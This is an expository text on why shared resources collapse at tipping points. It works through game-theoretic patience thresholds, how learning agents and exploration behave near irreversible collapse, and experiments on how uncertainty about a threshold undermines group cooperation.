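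The environment is either prosperous or degraded, and the model has no resource stock. In each period of prosperity, each of N agents either restrains itself or overuses the environment. Every agent receives fcn/N, where n is the number who restrain themselves, c is the cost of restraint, and f is a factor between 1 and N. Those who restrain themselves receive that amount minus c. Without the risk of collapse, a single period would be a prisoner's dilemma.

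Overuse can also cause the environment to collapse, with probability q_c × d/N if d of the N agents overuse. Once degraded, the environment recovers with probability q_r per period, whatever the agents do, so collapse can last a very long time but is not an absorbing state. Every agent receives a negative payoff, m, in any period that begins or ends in the degraded state.

*Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the game with two agents and the parameters f = 1.2, c = 5, m = −5, q_c = 0.2 and q_r = 0.01.

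| Choices in the prosperous state | Reward if there is no collapse | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 1 each | 0% |
| One overuses | 3 for the overuser, −2 for the other | 10% |
| Both overuse | 0 each | 20% |

*A collapse costs each agent 5 per period and lasts 100 periods on average.*

### How much patience restraint requires

These numbers determine the discount factors at which the agents' incentives change. Suppose the other agent always restrains itself. An agent that does the same gets 1 in the current period. If it overuses instead, it gets 3 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, an average of 2.2. Overuse therefore yields 1.2 more on average in the current period, but raises the risk of starting the next period in the degraded state by ten percentage points.

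Let D be the difference in long-run value between the prosperous and the degraded state. If both agents restrain themselves, the two states differ by 6 in the current period, and 99% of the gap carries over to the next period because recovery is so unlikely:

D = 6 + 0.99γD, so D = 6/(1 − 0.99γ)

Restraint is the better choice if the expected future loss, 0.1γD, is at least 1.2. Solving for γ gives a critical discount factor of 0.67.

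If the other agent always overuses, restraint brings an average of −2.3 in the current period and overuse brings −1, so the immediate gain from overuse is 1.3. There is also less to protect, because the other agent may cause a collapse anyway. The states now differ by 4 in the current period, and only 79% of the gap carries over:

D = 4/(1 − 0.79γ)

Restraint becomes the better choice once 0.1γD reaches 1.3, which requires a discount factor of 0.91.

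| Discount factor | Future cost of overuse if the other restrains (gain now: 1.2) | Future cost of overuse if the other overuses (gain now: 1.3) | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.33 | Both overuse |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.74 | Both restrain, or both overuse |
| 0.95 | 9.58 | 1.52 | Both restrain |

Below 0.67 the game is a tragedy of the commons, in which each agent overuses the resource no matter what the other does. Between 0.67 and 0.91 it is a coordination problem, in which each agent does best by matching the other. Above 0.91 each agent restrains itself no matter what the other does, which Barfuss, Donges and colleagues call a "comedy of the commons". The agents need no reputations, threats or agreements for this, since they respond only to the current state of the environment.

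How patient agents must be to avoid collapse depends on the length of a period and the speed of collapse. Barfuss (2024), in *Dynamic Interactions*, reproduces the 2020 result with one-year periods, a collapse that takes about 50 years under full overuse and a recovery that takes about 10,000. With f, c and m as before, Barfuss's formulas give critical discount factors of 0.970 and 0.995, or annual discount rates of about 3% and 0.5%. Two states that discount the future at 5% a year would let the environment collapse, but at 2% each would hold back if it expected the other to.

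### Severity, distance and the number of users

Patience has little effect if agents expect a collapse to be mild. In the two-agent example, cutting the harm per period from 5 to 3 raises the first critical discount factor to 0.78 and removes the second. Mutual overuse then remains an equilibrium however much the agents care about the future. Raising the harm to 10 lowers the critical values to 0.39 and 0.56. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* likewise reports that concern for the future can transform the game only if the collapse is severe enough.

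The collapse must also be some way off for restraint to depend on patience. If mutual overuse were certain to cause a collapse in the same period, even agents who ignored the future would hold back, because the immediate penalty would exceed the gain. Avoiding a slow collapse takes patience, and short-sighted users find slow collapses easiest to ignore.

The number of users matters more. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary of the finding is that with more actors, a collapse has to be more severe to make them cooperate. With N agents, each one's overuse adds only q_c/N to the risk, so the harm to each agent has to grow roughly in proportion to N to deter it. At a discount factor of 0.75 and with the other parameters unchanged, restraint becomes an equilibrium for two agents if a collapse harms each of them by 3.6 per period. The required harm rises to 54 for ten agents and 629 for a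 hundred. As the number of agents grows, the required harm divided by that number approaches a constant that doesn't depend on f. An agent in a large group gets back almost nothing of what its own restraint contributes, so the size of the public benefit has almost no effect on its choice.

This strengthens the incentive view for large groups. A flood or a ruined climate can hurt every inhabitant in full, but no physical law makes the harm to each person grow with the number of people who cause it. In a fishery, each boat often has less to lose when there are more boats. Fear of collapse is most convincing as a restraint when there are a few large users and each noticeably affects the risk.

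Because restraint depends on the harm that agents expect, disagreement about that harm can undo cooperation. At a discount factor of 0.75, a sceptic that expects a harm below 3.6 overuses the resource even if the other agent holds back. An agent that foresees this will restrain itself only if it expects a harm above 7.3. If it believes the true figure of 5, it overuses too, although two agents with that belief could have cooperated. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues suggest that polarised beliefs about climate change threaten international agreements in this way.

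### Whether learners find the better outcome

Agents who start away from an equilibrium may never reach it. This objection matters most in the range where mutual restraint and mutual overuse are both equilibria, because equilibrium analysis alone does not determine which will occur.

Barfuss, Donges and colleagues therefore also modelled agents that learn, using a form of actor-critic learning. Each agent keeps a probability for each action in each state. Barfuss gives the update as

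new probability ∝ old probability × exp(ηQ)

Q is the long-run reward the agent can expect from the action, given how the other agents currently behave, and η sets the speed of learning. The agent then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Actions with higher expected rewards become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

Each agent's Q is an exact average over everything that could happen, as if the agent had collected unlimited experience between updates or had a perfect model of the environment and of the others' current behaviour. The rule therefore tests whether selfish learning leads to restraint when the danger is easy to discover.

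The equation has the same form as one biologists use to model how strategies spread through a population. Santos and Pacheco applied that evolutionary approach to shared risks in 2011, and *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* works through a simple case. Two players must together contribute an amount equal to one player's endowment. If they fall short, they may lose whatever they have kept. When the risk of that loss is below 50%, a player's expected loss from contributing nothing is smaller than half the target, and a population whose members copy successful strategies stops contributing, whatever its initial mix. Above 50%, paying a fair share also becomes an equilibrium, and the outcome depends on how many players share at the start. With these payoffs, sharers take over at a risk of 60% only if they initially make up more than two-thirds of the population. At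 a risk of 80%, they need only a little over a quarter.

Barfuss found the same dependence on the starting point among learners. In one set of runs of the two-agent game, at a discount factor of 0.75, one agent began by restraining itself 95% of the time. If the other began below about 16.5%, both ended up always overusing the resource, and if it began slightly above that, both always held back. Near that threshold, the agents took about four times as long to settle as when the second agent began near zero.

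Small changes in patience can have equally large effects. Barfuss ran the game from 250 random starting points at each of several discount factors, and restraint took over abruptly as the discount factor rose. In another experiment, Barfuss gradually raised the discount factor from 0.6 to 0.9 and then lowered it again while a single pair of agents kept learning. These agents used SARSA, a related method in which they always explore a little. They overused the resource until the discount factor reached about 0.83, then switched suddenly to restraint and kept it up until the discount factor had fallen to about 0.71.

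This is hysteresis in behaviour, like the gap between the rainfall level at which forest turns to savanna and the level at which savanna turns back to forest. Both switches occur at discount factors between 0.67 and 0.91, the range in which the algebra gives two equilibria. One is below and the other above 0.78, the discount factor above which restraint is the better reply to an agent that overuses half the time. At 0.78, two identical pairs of agents can behave in opposite ways because their histories differ. A temporary change in concern for the future could therefore have a lasting effect, with a rise establishing restraint or a fall ending it.

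### Patience among agents that learn from samples

The simulations answer the objection for one game, and *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) answers it more generally. It proves that if a strategy prescribes the strictly best action for every agent in every situation, agents that start close enough to it will settle on it. This kind of strict equilibrium is therefore a stable outcome of both Q-learning and actor-critic learning.

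They apply the result to a game with a productive and a degraded environment. Cooperating costs an agent c and gives the other agent a benefit of b₁ in the productive state or b₂ in the degraded one. Any defection degrades the environment in the next period, and mutual cooperation restores it. Always cooperating is stable if

γ > c/(b₁ − b₂)

With c = 1, b₁ = 5 and b₂ = 2, the discount factor only has to exceed one-third. It was 0.999 in the simulations, and agents whose initial estimates favoured defection consistently learned to cooperate.

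Patience did less for larger groups. In a version where each defector adds to the risk of degradation, f₁ and f₂ are the factors by which contributions grow in the two states. Cooperation among k agents is stable only if

k < f₁ + γ(f₁ − f₂)

With the values that Geng and colleagues used, 2.8 and 1.2, the limit is 4.4 even for agents that value the future as much as the present, so groups of five or more cannot sustain full cooperation. One reason is that full cooperation restores the environment after a single period. A defector therefore risks only a brief loss, and caring more about later periods makes little difference.

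Learners can also show restraint for reasons unrelated to the future. Geng and colleagues show that Q-learners can keep cooperating in a one-shot game where defection always has the higher payoff, if they begin with optimistic estimates and explore too little to correct them. When a benefit of 2 costs 1 to provide, the effect disappears once the agents choose at random more than about 29% of the time. To show that a group's restraint comes from fear of collapse, an experimenter would have to change the threat or the discount factor and see whether the agents' behaviour changed.

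The theory also explains how learners can escape from mutual overuse even when it is stable. Real learners estimate the value of an action from a limited batch of experiences, and chance sometimes makes restraint look better in that batch than it is. If enough of these errors coincide, the agents start to restrain themselves and find that restraint brings higher rewards. Smaller batches vary more, so escapes happen sooner. When mutual restraint is risk-dominant and exploration is rare, the agents move towards it more often than away from it, and they spend most of their time there.

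This escape from overuse depends on the resource being able to recover. Every state in these learning games is recoverable, so agents can try overuse, suffer for it and try again. Diekert notes that an irreversible threshold rules out a process that gradually leads users to the better equilibrium. A group that starts out overusing such a resource may destroy it before chance leads its members to restraint.

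## The case that overshoot is a failure of learning

Users who want a resource to last can still destroy it if they can find its limit only by trial and error. Overshoot can then happen without conflicting interests or indifference to the future, so even a careful sole owner could overshoot.

### What a learner sees before the edge

The reservoir in the earlier example never refills once its users exceed its limit of 50 units. A learner that raises its use from 46 units to 47, 48, 49 and 50 gets a larger reward each time and finds the reservoir full again the next year. In the year it draws 51, it gets its largest reward so far. Its records up to that point show no difference between the 50th unit and the ones before it. In GovSim, the lake's fish stock shrinks for three months before it runs out, which gives its users some warning.

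A learner's prediction for an untried action depends on how it stores its estimates. A table with a separate entry for each action contains no information about 51 units until the agent tries that amount. A neural network generalizes from similar actions, so if rewards rise steadily up to 50 units, it tends to predict a higher reward for 51.

The loss also comes late. With a discount factor of 0.9, drawing 50 units a year forever is worth 500 and drawing 51 once is worth 51, but in the first year the only visible difference is one extra unit.

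A learner's good evidence can go out of date when other learners change their behavior. If four users draw 9 units each, a fifth can safely draw 12, for a total of 48. Once the others discover that drawing 10 units gives a higher reward than drawing 9, the same 12 units bring the total to 52. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* that mathematical guarantees for a single learner generally fail when several agents learn at once, and that training can then oscillate or collapse.

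An absorbing state makes this worse because learning by trial and error depends on repetition. At a learning rate of 0.1, one bad result moves an estimate only a tenth of the way towards that result. After an irreversible collapse, the agent gets no second result and has no later decision in which to use the corrected estimate.

### The arithmetic of rare experiments

Agents that already know the right action can still destroy a resource if they keep exploring. Suppose five agents use a resource exactly at its limit. Each makes a random greedy choice 2% of the time, independently of the others, and one such choice is enough to cross the threshold. The resource then has a 0.98⁵, or about 90%, chance of surviving one round, and a 0.98²⁵⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of surviving 50. More than half of such groups would lose the resource within seven rounds.

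| Situation | Chance that the resource survives 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Five agents, each greedy 2% of the time | 0.6% |
| One agent, greedy 2% of the time | 36% |
| Five agents, each greedy 0.2% of the time | 61% |
| Five agents at 2%, but a collapse takes two greedy choices in the same round | 82% |

*Illustrative calculations.*

Larger groups are in more danger even though no agent is selfish, because each agent adds its own random choices. Leaving room for one mistake per round protects the resource better than making mistakes a tenth as often. For a group of five to have a 90% chance of surviving 50 rounds right at the threshold, each agent could make a greedy choice only about once in 2,400 decisions. An agent that cautious would probably try nothing new in all 50 rounds.

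Programmers often reduce exploration as training goes on, which helps but does not remove the conflict. The standard proof that Q-learning finds the best strategy assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever. If a resource can collapse permanently, any agent that met this condition would eventually destroy it.

The calculation applies to agents that learn on the real resource, use it up to its limit and experiment at random. People usually choose their experiments deliberately, and the users in Diekert's model search for the limit at most once. Anyone who can train agents elsewhere can switch off exploration before the agents use the real resource.

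### One manager and no rivals

If overshoot comes from a failure to learn, it should persist when a resource has only one user. Lindkvist and Norberg (2014), in *Modeling experiential learning*, tested this with a simulated agent that managed a renewable resource alone. The agent knew nothing in advance about how the resource grew and had to learn by harvesting it. Lindkvist and Norberg compared its performance with that of an optimal strategy based on perfect knowledge of that growth.

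Lindkvist and Norberg's learning agent reached 90% of the optimal efficiency when the resource grew logistically. When they added a threshold, efficiency fell to 65%, because the agent's experiments could make the resource collapse. The agent had no rivals in either case, so competition cannot explain the difference. They concluded that such an agent does best when it experiments an appropriate amount, values future stocks highly and adapts to new knowledge at a modest rate.

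Not all of the missing 35% is error. The optimal strategy assumes information that a manager who starts out ignorant must give up some of the return to obtain. In the earlier example from Diekert's model, even a rational sole owner who knew only that 20 units were safe accepted a 20% risk of collapse. Rogers (2013), in *Managing ecological systems with unknown threshold locations*, simulated a shallow lake that phosphorus can push into a worse condition, with decision-makers who took the value of information into account. These decision-makers generally accepted a greater risk of crossing the threshold to learn where it was. A single collapse may therefore be bad luck after a reasonable gamble, and only consistent overuse points to a mistake.

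People can overshoot even when they don't share the resource. *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (Moxnes, 1998) reports an experiment in which 83 people, mostly from the Norwegian fishing industry, each managed a separate copy of the same simulated fish stock. Each had exclusive rights, so nobody could gain by catching fish before someone else did. They still built too many boats, ending with an average of 60% more capacity than they needed, and reduced the stock to an average of 15% below its optimal level. Moxnes suggests that they probably misunderstood feedback, meaning how their decisions would affect the stock and how the stock would in turn affect later catches.

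Moxnes's *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource* describes a second experiment, in which the losses were much larger. It was based on reindeer herding in West Finnmark, Norway, where reindeer graze on lichen that earlier herds had badly depleted. For 12 simulated years, 48 people working alone set the number of reindeer, aiming to earn as much as possible over an unlimited future. The best policy was worth 1,184 million Norwegian kroner. The average participant achieved 342 million, or 29% of that, and half achieved less than 10%. Every participant erred towards overgrazing.

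Half of the participants received exact figures for how fast lichen regrows at each level. They averaged 509 million kroner, compared with 175 million for the rest, but still achieved only 43% of the possible value. A separate explanation of how lichen grows had no significant effect.

Moxnes concluded that most participants thought in static terms, as if a given amount of lichen could support a given herd. But depleted lichen regrows slowly, so a herd that a healthy pasture could feed will keep depleting a poor one. The five users of the GovSim lake make the same mistake if they overfish for one month and then return to 10 tons each. Participants who did better tended to cut the herd when the lichen declined, with a delay of about a year and a half. That rule can work when damage builds up gradually, but near a sudden threshold the decline may become visible too late.

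Both experiments show that people can overuse a resource without any conflict of interest. Neither included groups for comparison, so neither measured how much rivalry would have added. Both also concern gradual depletion. In the reindeer experiment, even people who had the exact growth figures often failed to work out what to do with them, so these managers would have needed more than knowledge of where a limit lies.

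Groups can fail in the same way after they have settled their conflicts. In *Cooperation Is Not Enough*, Schill, Wijermans and colleagues (2016) built a simulation to reproduce patterns from experiments in which groups shared a resource. Some cooperative groups in those experiments took too much, and others took less than they safely could. Schill and colleagues argue that groups also need ecological knowledge and ways of dealing with uncertainty.

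### Learners that can start again

Learning agents can do well near a tipping point if they have practised enough. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to manage a simulated ecosystem in slowly worsening conditions. The agent started without a model of the ecosystem. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions, and training adjusts the network to increase the agent's rewards.

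The ecosystem declines only slightly as an environmental parameter, such as temperature, rises from 0.19. At about 0.215 the ecosystem drops into a much poorer condition, and a manager can restore it only by lowering the parameter to 0.165. Each year the manager can pay to counter the deterioration. The cost rises with the square of the effort, so doubling the effort in one year quadruples the cost.

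Lapeyrolerie and colleagues compared the trained agent with a fixed rule that exactly cancelled each year's deterioration. The rule held the ecosystem close to the tipping point, and random shocks eventually pushed most of 100 simulated ecosystems across it. The agent made a large effort at first to move the ecosystem further from the tipping point, and its average rewards overtook the rule's after about 200 steps. The agent kept most ecosystems above the tipping point. When one crossed, the agent usually made a large enough effort to bring it back, and it gave up on only three of the 100.

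The fixed rule was easy to beat because it built no safety margin and could not reverse a collapse. The ecosystem could also recover, at a cost. *Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) set a harder test, comparing trained agents with two common rules in four simulated fisheries. One rule leaves a fixed stock in the water, and the other catches a fixed share of the fish. In a one-species fishery near its tipping point, the agent learned the better of the two rules, which was to leave a fixed stock. In the two most complex fisheries, each with three interacting species, it beat both rules and rarely let a population crash.

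These agents could learn from collapses because training continued after each one on a new fishery with restored stocks. A run lasted up to 200 years but ended early if any species fell 90–95% below its natural abundance. The agent then lost its future catch and received a penalty of 100/t, where t was the year of the crash. The penalty was 20 points for a crash in year 5 and one point for a crash in year 100. Training took an hour or less on a computer with two commercial graphics processors.

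Restarting turns an absorbing state into an ordinary bad result that the agent can learn from many times. If somebody restored the resource after each collapse in the 2% example, 10,000 rounds of practice at the edge would contain about 960 collapses. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues say such agents need thousands to millions of training steps. A million steps in runs of at most 200 years would cover at least 5,000 fisheries. Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, see this as a major advantage of reinforcement learning, because simulations give agents orders of magnitude more feedback than the real environment alone could.

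A simulator helps only if it includes the threshold, because an agent trained on fish that always recover has no reason to keep a real population above its critical stock. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues tested a trained agent on past records of Argentine hake, whose stocks fell sharply between 1986 and 2014. In most years the agent set quotas well below the actual catches, and it would eventually have closed the fishery, but nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered under those quotas. Success with simulators shows that agents can learn to respect a threshold that someone has already built into the simulator, but not how anyone first discovers that threshold.

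### Caution from safe data

A manager may be able to avoid a threshold without locating it. Boettiger, Mangel and Munch (2014), in *Avoiding tipping points in fisheries management through Gaussian Process Dynamic Programming*, simulated a fish population with a critical stock of 5 and a carrying capacity of 8. They then asked which harvest policy a manager should infer from 40 years of observations, none of them from the region where the population collapses.

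The usual approach is to fit several growth models to the data and choose the best. Near the healthy stock level, models with and without a threshold make nearly the same predictions, and two common statistical criteria favoured a model without one because it had fewer parameters. When Boettiger and colleagues managed 100 simulated fisheries according to that model, it consistently led to overfishing and collapse. The error came from assuming that the pattern seen near healthy stock levels would hold at dangerously low ones, not from careless experiments.

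Their alternative uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that considers many possible curves for how this year's stock determines next year's. Two stock levels a distance d apart have a correlation of

exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how far the influence of an observation reaches. At a distance of ℓ the correlation is 0.61, and at three times that distance it is 0.01. The possible curves therefore stay close together near the data and spread apart elsewhere. A second step, dynamic programming, works backwards from the future to find the catch with the best expected total, counting the chance that the stock follows one of the worse curves.

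This method came close to the best possible long-term catch and kept the stock away from the threshold. Boettiger and colleagues got similar results on 96 further sets of simulated data. However, they had built pessimistic assumptions into the method. Without nearby data, it predicts that next year's stock will be zero, and a population that reaches zero is assumed to stay there. They acknowledge that such starting assumptions can strongly affect the policy.

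A manager who always keeps a stock near familiar levels can't discover that a lower level would be safe or more productive. Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist, has long argued that managers should fish new stocks down to very low levels and let them recover to learn how they grow. Boettiger and colleagues agree that this would improve the estimates but call it "a rather risky policy" where tipping points may exist.

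### Exploration where collapse is temporary

If a resource can recover, exploration can make lasting cooperation more likely. Geng and colleagues showed this with two agents in an environment that is either prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and the other gains 5. Any defection degrades the environment, and both agents then earn nothing until it recovers, which has a 5% chance of happening each period.

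Their agents use actor-critic learning with an added reward for keeping their choices varied. Let z be the logarithm of the odds that an agent cooperates, D the long-run advantage of cooperating over defecting, and η the strength of exploration. Learning then follows

dz/dt = D − ηz

Without exploration, an agent's preference for an action grows as long as that action looks better, so a long history of defection takes a long time to undo. Exploration makes old preferences fade, so agents that mostly defect begin to cooperate more often. If both happen to cooperate more, the environment stays prosperous for longer, which makes further cooperation more valuable. The preferences settle where z = D/η.

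| Exploration strength η | How often each agent cooperates in the end |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% or almost always, depending on where the agents start |
| 1.5 | Almost always |
| 3 | 52% or almost always, depending on where the agents start |
| 5.5 | 51% |

*Calculated from Geng and colleagues' equations for a discount factor of 0.9.*

At an exploration strength of 0.5, only about half of the possible starting points led to cooperation. At 1.5, they all did. At 5.5, the agents chose almost at random, whatever the consequences. Moderate exploration therefore produced cooperation in groups that would otherwise have kept defecting.

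This is consistent with the 2% example, in which exploration is fatal, because exploration works differently in the two cases. In the 2% example, the error rate stays the same however much is at stake. Geng and colleagues' agents explore less when one action is clearly better, and at a strength of 1.5 they end up defecting less than once in a million choices. The danger comes earlier, while they are still learning. Two agents that each cooperate 13% of the time have a less than 2% chance of keeping the environment prosperous for another round. After each collapse, they wait 20 periods on average for another chance to learn.

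Without recovery, they would usually get only one round. Geng and colleagues' derivation assumes that the environment can move from any state to any other, which excludes a permanent collapse. Much of the theory of learning in changing environments, including Barfuss's work, makes the same assumption. These results apply better to a polluted lake that clears up after a few years than to an extinct fish stock.

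### Cooperation after the resource is gone

Wang, Hua and Liu (2026), in *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*, studied learners whose resource can disappear permanently. Agents on a network choose between cooperating and defecting, and learn a value for each action from their own payoffs. They do not observe the resource, whose level n runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (abundant). If x is the average probability of cooperation, the level in the next round is

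n + n(1 − n)(3x − 1)/τ

Resource levels below 0 become 0, and levels above 1 become 1. The resource grows when agents cooperate more than a third of the time and shrinks when they cooperate less. The response time τ determines how quickly it changes. For example, if the resource is at 0.5 and agents cooperate 20% of the time, it falls by 0.01 in a round when τ is 10. When τ is 0.1, the calculated fall is 1, which is more than the 0.5 that remains, so the level becomes 0. Once the level reaches 0, it stays there.

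Wang and colleagues started the agents at a low level of cooperation. In one version of the game, defection yields a higher payoff when the resource is abundant, and cooperation does when it is depleted. With a response time τ of 0.1, the resource was gone after the first round, before the agents had time to adjust. Cooperation then rose, but too late to save the resource. At response times of 2, 5 and 10, the agents learned in time to affect the resource, which settled at an intermediate level.

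The agents started to cooperate because the game made cooperation the better choice once the resource was at zero. Two cooperators each received a payoff of 5 at that point, compared with 3 when the resource was abundant. Few real users would be better off after destroying a shared resource. The useful part of the result is the timing, because better behaviour cannot undo a permanent loss, whatever causes the improvement.

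Timing also mattered in the opposite version of the game, where abundance favours cooperation and depletion favours defection. At response times of 0.1, 2 and 5, the resource ran out and cooperation stayed low. At a response time of 10, agents learned to cooperate before the resource ran out, and it grew to its maximum.

Faster learning is not always better, though. Lindkvist and Norberg favoured a modest rate of adapting when a threshold was present. With Örjan Ekeberg, they later studied how to manage renewable resources during environmental change. In their model, the resource grew logistically, and the learner updated its estimates after each interaction with the resource and chose its actions by a weighted random rule (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2017). For that problem, they favoured high learning rates, modest exploration and a high value on future outcomes (CoMSES, *LBD Model*).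 A manager has to respond quickly to a real change in the environment but should not overreact to a few good harvests near a threshold.

Users can also learn from one another, and *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere*, a review of models that link human behaviour to ecosystems, reports that this social learning tends to destabilise harvested resources when it is rapid. In some forest models, landowners who learned quickly from one another all harvested at the same time, and forest cover fell rapidly before slowly recovering. In models of networks of similar resources, the outcome changed from sustainable to unsustainable once social learning became about as fast as ecological change. When users copy one another that quickly, a profitable level of harvest can spread before its effect on the resource becomes visible.

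## Does uncertainty about the threshold destroy restraint?

Fear of collapse can restrain selfish users who know the threshold, but users of real fisheries and aquifers rarely know it. Several laboratory experiments have found that groups fail to avoid collapse when they are unsure where the threshold is, while fishers in a field experiment caught less when the threshold was uncertain. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the participants were uncertain about different things.

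### When one more chip pays for itself

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty about the threshold a group can tolerate. The participants were 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played once in groups of ten. They paid to prevent a loss instead of taking from a resource. Each player could put up to 20 poker chips into a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each of the ten players, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. The chips represented cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, although the instructions did not mention the climate.

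In one version, the threshold was 150 chips. In four others, a computerised spinning wheel chose it after the game from a range centred on 150, with every value equally likely. Each group's cheap chips added up to 100, so no group could be safe without expensive ones.

Suppose the range is w chips wide. Once the pool has reached the bottom of the range, each extra chip lowers the chance of the loss by 1/w. An expensive chip then returns to its buyer

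€0.05 + €15/w

This covers the €1 price only if w is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. The comparison of private gain and expected private loss is the same as before, with 1/w as the change in risk. The group receives ten times as much from each chip, so it gains from buying up to the top of the range in all five versions.

| Threshold | Private return on a €1 chip | Average group total | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
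|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

*Results from Barrett and Dannenberg. The returns apply once the pool has reached the bottom of the range.*

Widening the range by five chips at each end, from 145–155 to 140–160, turned frequent success into complete failure. At 145–155, the six groups that were not certain to be safe had a 30–80% chance of avoiding the loss. At 140–160, the most generous group contributed 139 chips, one short of the lowest possible threshold. Only one group in the three wider ranges had any chance of avoiding the loss, and its 107 chips in the 100–200 version gave it a 7% chance.

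Players have a small incentive to hold back when the threshold lies between 140 and 160. If everyone else gives 16 chips, a player who withholds their six expensive chips saves €6. They lose €0.30 in returns from the pool and take a 30% risk of losing €15, an average loss of €4.50, which leaves them €1.20 ahead. When the range is 145–155, a player who withholds five expensive chips from a pool of 155 saves €5 but loses €7.75 on average.

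Misjudging the threshold does not explain the failures. When Barrett and Dannenberg asked players to guess the threshold, the average guess was between 149 and 151 in every version. Players facing wider ranges were no less confident, and their attitudes to risk were similar. Groups also did not need an obvious way to split the contributions. Ten players cannot divide 155 chips equally, yet groups that needed 155 for full safety contributed almost that many.

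Incentives don't explain all of the behaviour, though. Purely selfish players would have contributed nothing in the three wider ranges, but at 140–160 a third of players still gave 16 chips, their full share. Before choosing, players had proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding. The average pledge was about 15 chips in all five versions, but players broke their pledges more often as the range widened. The share who said they had trusted the others "very much" to keep their pledges fell from 47% at 145–155 to 27% at 140–160 and 10% at 100–200.

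Distrust makes the problem worse, because a player who expects the pool to miss the range altogether gets back only €0.05 from an expensive chip, no matter how severe the loss would be.

The earlier experiment in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) found that groups could still cooperate when they did not know how bad crossing the threshold would be. For someone who cares about average earnings, an even chance of losing €10 or €20 deters as much as a certain loss of €15. Uncertainty about the threshold's location weakens the deterrent because it makes any one chip less likely to determine whether the group avoids collapse.

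The critical width of 15.8 chips is specific to this game. If the loss were €30 instead of €15, the critical width would double to 31.6, and players in the 135–165 version could in theory sustain full contributions. A group could therefore tolerate more uncertainty about a threshold that is more harmful to cross.

### A warning halfway through

Scientists hope to narrow the uncertainty with early warning signals, such as statistical signs that an ecosystem is losing its ability to recover from disturbances. In practice, people would receive such a warning after years of not knowing where the threshold was. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether a warning would still come in time to change people's behavior.

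In one experiment, 240 people, mostly students and staff at an Australian university, played in groups of six. Each person started with $40 and paid $0, $2 or $4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account fell short of a threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was equally likely to be any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $240. After the fifth round, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that the range had shrunk, either to $84–156 or to $108–132. Before the first and sixth rounds, players exchanged non-binding proposals and pledges.

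| What groups knew | Average total | Groups that reached $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 40% | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 70% | 61% |

*Results from Hurlstone and colleagues, with ten groups in each row.*

Only the narrow warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game. The reason is easiest to see when a group has reached $120 and each player has $20 left. Paying another dollar then costs a player $0.55 on average, because a player who doesn't pay it has a 50% chance of keeping all of it and a 50% chance of keeping a tenth. After the narrow warning, paying that dollar raises the chance of success by 1/24, which is worth $0.75 to a player with $18 at stake. It is worth $0.25 after the wider warning and $0.08 with no warning,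 so a self-interested player would pay at this point only after the narrow warning.

Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that selfish players who received the narrow warning would stop at a total of about $125, which gives a 70% chance of success but falls short of the $132 needed for full safety. The groups' average almost exactly matched this prediction, and only 20% of the groups reached $132. Their proposals had centred on $120, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. Full safety required an equal share of $22 from each player instead of $20. They could have afforded this, since every player could still pay up to $20 after the warning.

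The improvement in the groups' chances, from 42% to 61%, was not statistically significant. With ten groups in each condition, the experiment could not reliably distinguish a moderate improvement from luck. The two percentages also understate how much behaviour changed. A total of $101 gives a 42% chance of success when the range is $0–240 but no chance when it is $108–132, so groups that ignored the narrow warning would have done far worse than 42%. This dependence on the range also explains how slightly higher payments under the wider warning came with a slightly lower chance of success.

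In the version without a warning, groups mostly faced disaster because safety was too expensive, and their failures are no evidence that cooperation had broken down. Even a perfectly united group would have paid in only about $107, because beyond that each extra dollar costs the six players together more than they gain from it. That plan has a 44% chance of success. The actual groups had a 42% chance, and their payments were close to those of the united group and far above the $11 that selfish players would have paid. In the Magdeburg game, by contrast, full safety was always the best plan for the group, so failure there meant that players had not cooperated.

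Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may have to fall to somewhere between 30% and 10% of the threshold value before people act, but the two experiments do not support a common percentage. In the successful warning, the threshold was within 10% of $120. The Magdeburg range of 140–160 was narrower, within 7% of 150, yet every group failed. The precision a group needs depends on the costs and losses it faces, so fishery managers and climate negotiators cannot use these games to determine how precise a warning must be.

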